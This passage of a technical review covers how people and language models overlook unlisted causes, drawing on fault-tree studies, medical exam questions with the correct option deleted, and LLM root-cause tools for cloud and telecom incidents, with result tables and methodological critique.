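Slovic and colleagues call their explanation "out of sight, out of mind". People judge a cause to be common if they can easily think of examples, and a list makes them think of the items on it. *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES* (1994) tested this against two other explanations. One was that participants may not find the cover story credible. The other was that the branches are ambiguous, so that a student who sees no ignition branch may count a fouled spark plug as an engine problem. The experiment supported the memory explanation and found that ambiguity made the bias worse. Counting spark plugs as engine problems cannot explain much of the bias in the 1978 figures, because the engine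 branch gained only 4 points while "all other problems" fell 33 points short.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers a rival explanation, that people may start by giving every category on the page an equal share and then adjust too little. Seven categories would start at 14% each and four at 25%, so each remaining branch would gain when others disappear, which fits the rise in the battery's share. However, students who started at 25% for "all other problems" and adjusted towards 47% should have ended between the two, and their average was 14%, so equal starting shares are probably not the whole explanation. The bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, though even top experts in decision analysis showed it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a related 2003 experiment, also found that estimates depend on how the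 options are divided up, but that the effect varies more with context than expected.

Asking people to think of more missing causes can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to come up with many additional causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to come up with few. The first group found the task difficult and seem to have concluded that other causes must be rare. This happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject. More knowledgeable people relied on the causes they recalled. They were less biased by a shortened fault tree, but they still didn't fully correct for it.

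Some open-set methods need a prior probability for an unlisted fault. An engineer who estimates it while looking at the list will probably set it too low, as the mechanics did. Their estimate was about half what it should have been.

### Exam questions with the right answer deleted

The students and mechanics estimated frequencies without a particular car to diagnose. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead tested six language models on medical exam questions, which describe a case. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that this was the right answer in 68 of them. The check was needed because many exam questions ask for the best next step, and when the best option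 is removed, the second best may be acceptable.

| Model | Original questions right | Altered questions right | Questions lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 |

The prompt told all six models to reason step by step, but the two whose accuracy fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only ones built for such reasoning. However, "None of the other answers" was correct in every altered question, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100% on those questions. Bedi and colleagues did not measure how often the models would reject a list that contained the right answer, which is the other half of what an H-score measures.

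Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, ran a much larger version with 17 models and up to 1,200 questions from each of three sources. The hardest source was real cases from medical journals, each ending with the question of what the doctor should do next. When the options were three wrong answers and "None of the above", GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 30%. Several smaller models did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. Guo and colleagues did not examine how close the remaining options were to the correct answer, so some of the choices they counted as wrong may have been reasonable second choices.

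The models also rejected the list less often as it grew longer. With each additional wrong option, GPT-5.2's rejection rate fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy on questions that included the right answer. This could matter for a long cause list. If a model rejects three wrong options half the time, and each wrong option has the same independent chance of seeming right to the model, it would reject 15 wrong options only about 3% of the time, since $0.5^{5} \approx 0.03$. The real rate would probably fall more slowly, because some causes on a long list are clearly implausible.

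Newer models do better, but they still often fail to notice that the right answer has been deleted. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 questions that includes ordinary questions, questions whose right answer is missing, and unanswerable questions. Griot and colleagues had used the set in 2025 to argue that language models lack metacognition, the ability to judge their own knowledge.

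| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |

GPT-5.5 was highly confident even when it was wrong, so its confidence would not have warned a user about many of the missed cases.

The problem also occurs with questions in Polish. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that almost every model it tested was substantially less accurate when no option was correct.

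Ordinary exam scores are now too high to reveal this weakness. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 specialist questions correctly. Every question included the right answer among its options, so the score doesn't measure whether GPT-6 Sol would notice if the right answer were missing.

### Diagnosis with no options at all

An experimenter can also remove the whole list and ask the model for a diagnosis in its own words. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on about 3,150 medical questions in several forms, including the original options, the right option replaced by "None of the provided options", and free text. One question asks which step is most directly necessary for a beating heart cell to relax. The answer is that calcium ions flow out of the cell. The other three options all describe ions flowing in,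 so a model that understands the process should reject them when the right option is removed.

The three strongest models were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. They answered 87% to 91% of the questions correctly with the original options, 83% to 86% in free text, and only 55% to 64% with the right option deleted. So on at least about a fifth of the questions, each model gave the right answer in free text but chose a wrong option when the right one was missing.

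Other studies found that answering in free text is much harder. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 questions, and accuracy fell by 31.3 points on average without the options. Models with medical training seemed to depend on the options more than general models did. *ROUNDS* (2026) compared seven models on five sets of questions, and every model was less accurate without options on every set. On a set about skin diseases, average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. Qwen3-4B, a small model, fell from 79% to 25% on that set but lost only about 17 points on MedQA.

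Differences in the questions and the grading probably explain part of the disagreement. Cocchieri and colleagues dropped questions that make sense only with their options. They also had a language model match each free answer to one of the original four options where possible, which gives a vague answer a better chance of counting as correct. But they found that small models often did better in free text than with options, while *From Small to Large* found that options make small models look closer to large ones. The drop in accuracy from removing the options is therefore clearly larger for some models and subjects than for others.

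### Why models choose a wrong option

The list may anchor the model, so that it compares the options and picks the best one without checking whether any of them fits. *ReMedQA* supports this explanation, since the same models could often produce the right answer when they saw no list. Guo and colleagues' finding that longer lists lead to fewer rejections also fits.

The models may also have memorised the questions, which have been public for years, but simple memorisation would not predict the fall in accuracy. In the heart-cell question, "None of the provided options" replaces the deleted answer, C, so a model that had memorised the letter would still be right, and one that had memorised the wording could detect that it was missing. Bedi and colleagues suggest a subtler process, in which a model has learned which phrases usually go together and picks the option that best matches the pattern.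 Cocchieri and colleagues found some evidence of such shortcuts when they showed the models only the options, without the questions. The three strongest models still chose the right one 40% to 50% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

The fall may also come from the phrase "none of the above", which is an odd exam answer. Guo and colleagues tested other wordings on the journal cases. GPT-5.2 rejected the list about 50% of the time when the last option was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". The three wrong options were the same each time, so the list alone cannot explain the differences. However, the phrases also differ in meaning, since a model may be sure that none of the options is right without needing help.

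Adding "I don't know" as an option alongside "None of the above" helped little. On average, the models chose "I don't know" 5% to 9% of the time, depending on the source of the questions, and chose a wrong answer 52% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training on human ratings, which rewards helpful-sounding answers, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

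The list probably causes much of the fall in accuracy, and the wording adds to it. A prompt with a few solved examples in which "none of the above" is correct would help separate the two effects. Bedi and colleagues used no such examples and name this as a limitation.

### What carries over to machines

A "none of these" option on a cause list is a weak safeguard by itself. Students, mechanics and language models could all allow for missing causes but did so too little. The medical tests, which include a case to diagnose, show this shortfall only for language models.

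The rates are unlikely to carry over from exam questions to plants. Exam authors choose tempting wrong answers and state the relevant facts in words, while a plant supplies thousands of raw readings. Lists of possible causes are also often longer than four items. But an engineer can take another measurement or test a part, which an exam question doesn't allow.

Correct free-text answers show that a model can name a disease without a list of options, but not that it can diagnose an unknown one. The diseases in these questions are in the textbooks that language models train on, so they count as known, like the published faults in the plant experiment.

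The medical results suggest that a maintenance program based on a language model could first have the model diagnose the fault in its own words, before it sees the list, and then look for a matching cause. If nothing matched, the program would answer "unknown" and pass on the model's diagnosis as a lead. This would avoid the anchoring, but whenever the model misdiagnosed a listed fault, the program could wrongly answer "unknown". With a model that loses 30 points without its options, this would happen often.

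## Records of real incidents in cloud and telecom services

Records kept by companies that run large online services can show how often new faults occur in ordinary operation. When an email or storage service fails, an on-call engineer investigates and writes down the cause, so anyone with access to the records can check whether the same cause had occurred before. Experiments cannot show how often new faults occur in ordinary operation, because the researcher decides how many of the test cases are unknown faults.

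### How often the cause is new

*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of incidents in Transport, the Microsoft system that delivers about 150 billion emails a day. Experienced engineers had sorted the 653 incidents by root cause, and 163 (25%) fell into new categories. On-call engineers had no troubleshooting guide for these. In one, an attacker crashed servers by sending malicious data through a remote administration tool. In another, an invalid certificate replaced a working one, and services could no longer get the tokens they needed to use one another.

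With a share this high, the method that was right in only 28% of its rejections at the plant with 2% unknown faults would be right in 86%. New causes are probably so common in Transport partly because engineers keep changing the software, which creates new ways for it to fail. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a report in which Google traced a delay in Gmail deliveries to a configuration change of a kind its engineers often make to improve performance.

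The 25% share also depends on when the record begins. Chen and colleagues probably counted the first incident in each category during the year as new, even if the same cause had appeared the year before. A longer record would give a lower share.

New causes that recur usually do so soon. Of the incidents that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days. An invalid customer setting caused 11 incidents in 15 days, and a network problem that cut off an authentication service caused 22 in a week. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first repair may not fix the underlying cause, or that an outside service may keep failing.

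In a much larger Microsoft study, *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) started with 123,953 written causes from 2018 to 2022 and were left with 57,520 after removing exact duplicates. They did not measure the share of new causes, and the duplicates don't show that half the incidents were repeats, because one severe outage can trigger hundreds of reports with the same text. They note that rare incidents are common at Microsoft, and some of the engineers they interviewed doubted that language models would cope with them.

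### From an alert to a category

Ahmed and colleagues trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on past incidents. Given the title and summary from the first report of a new incident, each model wrote a cause in free text. For incidents they had resolved themselves, 25 engineers picked the best of five suggestions from each model and rated it from 1 to 5. The best model averaged 2.88. One engineer was impressed that a model had found a cause the team discovered only in its later review. Another worried that a wrong suggestion would make an investigation longer.

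Chen and colleagues gave the language model more evidence without retraining it. Their tool, RCACopilot, first runs a handler, a small program that engineers have written to do the checks they would otherwise do by hand for a given type of alert. A handler can use the three kinds of data that Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) distinguish in a survey of language models in IT operations. Metrics are measurements such as processor load, logs are records of events and errors, and traces follow a request from one program to the next.

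In one incident, a server could not look up the addresses of other machines. The error log showed only that the lookups had failed, which could have many causes. The handler also counted the server's UDP sockets, the connection points these lookups use. One process held 14,923 of the 15,276 sockets, so the server had run out of ports.

A language model next condenses the evidence to about 120 words, and a search program looks for similar past incidents. The program turns the evidence from each incident into a list of numbers and scores a pair of incidents $a$ and $b$ by

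$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{1+d}\; e^{-0.3\,|T(a)-T(b)|},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two lists and $T$ is the date. If the dates are in days, a past incident with identical evidence scores 1 on the same day, 0.05 after ten days and 0.0025 after 20. The formula thus strongly favours recent incidents, which suits causes that recur quickly. A cause that returns after three months has almost no chance of appearing in the results.

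The program picks the five incidents most similar to the new one, each from a different category. It gives a language model their summaries and categories, the new incident's summary, and a sixth option, "Unseen incident". The model chooses the incident most likely to share the new one's cause and explains the choice. If the incident looks new, the model can write a new category name. Experienced engineers then review the answer.

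Chen and colleagues used three quarters of the incidents as the record of past cases and tested the tool on the rest. The overall score in the table is essentially the share of incidents the tool put in the right category. The second score gives every category equal weight, however rare it is.

| Method | Overall score | Score with equal weight per category |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost classifier | 2.2% | 0.9% |
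| GPT-3.5 trained on past incidents | 10.3% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4 without past incidents | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| RCACopilot with GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 50.5% |
| RCACopilot with GPT-4 | 76.6% | 53.3% |

The comparison with plain GPT-4 is unfair, because a model can hardly predict Microsoft's category names without having been given them. In the last two rows, replacing GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4 added half a point, so most of the score probably came from the handlers and the search. The gap between the two columns shows that the tool did worse on rare categories.

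These scores date from 2023, and current language models are far better, but they would still receive only the five incidents that the search had found. When the paper appeared, more than 30 Microsoft teams had used the handlers, some for over four years, but only the Transport team had adopted the part that names a category. For a new kind of incident, a handler runs common checks and passes the results to the engineers. If no repair fits, it doesn't suggest one.

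### New causes with familiar symptoms

Chen and colleagues do not score new causes separately, so it is hard to tell from the overall score how well their tool diagnoses them. If a quarter of the test incidents had new causes, a tool could score about 76.6% by correctly diagnosing every repeat and 6% of the new causes, or 69% of the repeats and every new cause.

Chen and colleagues describe one new incident in detail. Many processes had crashed with errors in reading and writing data. RCACopilot had no similar case on record and produced the label "I/O Bottleneck", with the explanation that the errors came from functions that handle input and output. Engineers investigated and labelled the incident "DiskFull". Chen and colleagues consider the two labels closely aligned.

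The new label, "I/O Bottleneck", only partly matches the real cause, a full disk. It would send an engineer to the right part of the system, but it describes the symptom in slightly broader terms and suggests too much traffic instead of a lack of space. Chen and colleagues judged the match themselves and report only this one case.

Retrieval can mislead when a new cause produces familiar symptoms, because the search compares evidence rather than causes. In Transport, both the invalid customer setting and the unreachable authentication service left messages stuck in a queue. If only the first incident had been on record when the second occurred, the search would probably have returned it as a close match. Similarly, if the washing machine's wall pipe were blocked, searching a record of past repairs would bring up past cases of clogged filters.

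The "Unseen incident" option is meant to prevent this error, but it resembles the "none of the above" option that GPT-5.2 chose only about half the time when every other answer was wrong. "Unseen incident" is also the right choice for both a new cause and a known cause that the search failed to find, so an engineer who reads it still has to check the older records.

Past cases helped with repeated faults in Juniper's *RCA Copilot* (Shan, Banka and colleagues, 2025), a later tool with nearly the same name. The researchers at the network company injected eight faults into two test networks, had GPT-4 write a diagnosis and repair steps, and scored how similar each text was to a reference answer, with 1 as a perfect match. Including solved cases in the prompt raised the score from 0.66 to 0.95 for a route that silently dropped traffic, and from 0.50 to 0.86 for a timeout in network cards.

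The solved cases came from eight other recordings of the same kind of test network. If they covered the same eight faults, as the setup suggests, every test case repeated a fault from the solved cases. The experiment gives no evidence about faults outside those eight. Part of the gain may also come from style, since a model that has read a solved case can imitate its wording.

Telecom companies have built similar tools for their support tickets. *TeleDoCTR* (Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu, 2026) describes one for Nokia that sends a ticket to the right team, finds similar old tickets and writes a report on the fault. The tickets come from real networks, unlike the simulated drive tests in the telecom challenge. The root cause in the report comes from a given set, but a reader may not notice that the diagnosis is closed-set because the report describes the investigation and possible repairs in fluent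 free text.

### Cloud benchmarks with and without a list

Whether a benchmark tests open diagnosis depends on what the model receives. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,000 diagnoses of faults that experimenters injected into two demonstration applications. Of these faults, 152 came from GAIA, a public dataset, and 148 from part of OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark for finding the root causes of software failures. Both applications consist of many small programs, called services, that call one another, so a fault in one can show up as an alarm in another.

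The model received the alarms that followed a fault and could consult a map of the system. It had to give three ranked answers, each naming the faulty component, the type of fault and the path along which the fault spread. The prompt limited answers to a list of fault types and to components on the map, with no option for a fault outside either. The table shows the results of the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, counting an answer as correct only if both the component and the fault type were right.

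| | GAIA | Part of OpenRCA |
|---|---|---|
| Fault types on the list | 5 | 15 |
| Components on the map | 24 | 60 |
| First answer right | 31% | 3.5% |
| One of three answers right | 36% | 8.8% |
| One of three random guesses right | 6% | 0.4% |

The six models were all open, so a company could run them on its own computers, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better. But the six scored low even though the test was closed-set and the alarms were already picked out. When scored on fault type alone, some did worse than random guessing. On GAIA, three different random picks from five types include the right one 60% of the time, while Qwen3 scored 51% when it answered in a single pass.

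Riddell and colleagues then had GPT-5 check 3,073 of the transcripts for 16 kinds of error, and it found about five in the average transcript. In the most widespread errors, models cited alarms that did not exist, relied on weak evidence, claimed unsupported causal links, or blamed an event that came after its supposed effect. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the transcripts and agreed closely with GPT-5.

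Other errors were more closely associated with wrong answers. Models were at least 45% less likely to be right when they settled too early on one explanation, repeated themselves without progress, chose evidence arbitrarily or kept a conclusion that evidence had contradicted. These errors may not have caused the wrong answers, since a hard case could produce both. But settling too early and keeping a contradicted conclusion would be especially harmful with a new fault, because the first familiar explanation is always wrong and only later evidence can correct it.

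More data did not always help. When Riddell and colleagues removed the alarms based on traces, accuracy usually improved, apparently because with them the models followed the calls between services and ignored other connections, such as two services sharing a machine. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that adding the alert's description to the unsummarised evidence lowered RCACopilot's score from 68.9% to 52.5%.

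CloudIR-Bench comes closer to testing open diagnosis because it gives the model no list of causes. It contains 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The model reads a short summary of what went wrong and writes the cause in free text. Tran and colleagues removed sentences that gave the cause away. They then checked 375 diagnoses by hand, covering 125 incidents and three models: GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

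| Result | Diagnoses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right and precise | 7 | 2% |
| Right, but with details missing | 90 | 24% |
| Right, but with factual errors | 2 | 1% |
| Wrong, with invented facts | 84 | 22% |
| Wrong, with faulty reasoning | 73 | 19% |
| Wrong in other ways | 103 | 27% |
| No diagnosis, for lack of evidence | 16 | 4% |

The models were right in 26% of cases and declined to answer in only 4%. In one incident, a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, stopped customers from attaching files to support requests. The model gave the cause as "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads", which covers most of what could go wrong with an upload but not the actual cause.

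The low score is unsurprising because the summaries contain no logs or measurements. An experienced engineer could not have identified the load balancer from that summary either, and would have asked for more data. The benchmark therefore shows more about how rarely models report insufficient evidence than about how well they can diagnose faults.

Tran and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 five similar past incidents for each new one. On the three services with published results, its score for similarity in meaning rose by about one point or less out of 100. This gain is hard to interpret because the score stays near 80 for both right and wrong answers. The study does not separate repeated causes from new ones, and some models' training data may have included the public reports. The study therefore tests diagnosis without a list of causes, but it cannot show how models handle a cause that nobody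 has recorded.

A model that isn't given a list of causes can still end up repeating a small set of them. Ahmed and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, to write causes in free text. For 2,621 incidents it wrote only 160 different causes, many of them generic.

### Adding a new cause to the list

A rejected incident is useful later only if someone finds its cause and records it. In Transport, engineers assign the category after investigating, and the incident can then be added to the records that RCACopilot searches. RCACopilot can retrieve it when another incident has the same cause, without further training of the language model.

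Adding a cause to an ordinary classifier takes more work. The network needs another output and more training, and if engineers train it only on recordings of the new fault, it tends to stop recognising the old ones. They therefore have to keep the old recordings and train on everything together. Both Chen and colleagues and Shan and colleagues give the difficulty of repeated retraining as a reason to use retrieval. SIMCA avoids the problem too, because it models each class separately and an engineer can add a class without changing the others.

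Retrieval can still miss old causes, though. RCACopilot gives the language model only five categories, so a new category that resembles an old one may take its place. Retrieval also favors recent incidents, so it may leave out any cause that hasn't occurred for a few weeks.

Engineers must decide which unexplained incidents belong together before they label them. Nokia's experts attach tickets with similar symptoms to a single fault analysis. Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu train their search program on these groups, treating two tickets as similar if they share an analysis. A fault with $n$ tickets supplies $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of similar tickets, so one with ten tickets supplies 45 and one with a single ticket supplies none. A new fault can still contribute the pair formed by its ticket and its analysis, but most training pairs come from common faults.

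A program could group rejected incidents provisionally by measuring the distance between them, as RCACopilot does between new and old incidents. Engineers would then investigate one incident from each group, but they would need to check others before naming the group, because grouping by symptoms would have put Transport's two kinds of stuck messages together.

Engineers need to label incidents quickly because repeats come so soon. When the authentication service became unreachable 22 times in a week, a week-long review would have produced its label after the last outage. A provisional name such as "I/O Bottleneck" could help in the meantime, as long as the engineers replace it after the review. Otherwise one cause has two names, and the search treats them as two categories.

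### What the records leave out

Almost nobody outside the companies can check these results. Ahmed and colleagues could not release their incident records because they contain confidential data, and Transport's records are also internal. Public reports are a partial substitute, since companies choose what to disclose. Tran and colleagues considered nine providers for their benchmark but dropped three because most of those providers' reports explained too little, and a fourth, Amazon Web Services, because it had published only 17 reports.

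The labels also reflect the engineers' judgement. Broader categories, such as "configuration error", would combine many causes that Transport's engineers list separately and bring the share of new causes below 25%, while finer categories would raise it. The engineers write the label after the repair, when they know much more than anyone knew during the incident, so a model that reads only the first report may be unable to reach the same answer.

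These records largely omit incidents that nobody explained. Ahmed and colleagues used only incidents marked as resolved or mitigated, and Tran and colleagues excluded reports without a usable cause or repair. *LLM-Augmented Knowledge Base Construction For Root Cause Analysis* (Tran, Jaumard and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with the telecom company Ericsson that uses language models to turn resolved support tickets into rules linking symptoms to causes and repairs. Faults that experts could not resolve therefore never become rules.

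These omissions probably make new causes look rarer than they are, since engineers are more likely to give up on unfamiliar faults. If Transport had had 40 more incidents with new causes that were never explained, the share of new causes would have been 29% instead of 25%. All 653 recorded incidents have a category, so either the engineers explained every incident that year, or some categories are guesses and some incidents are missing.
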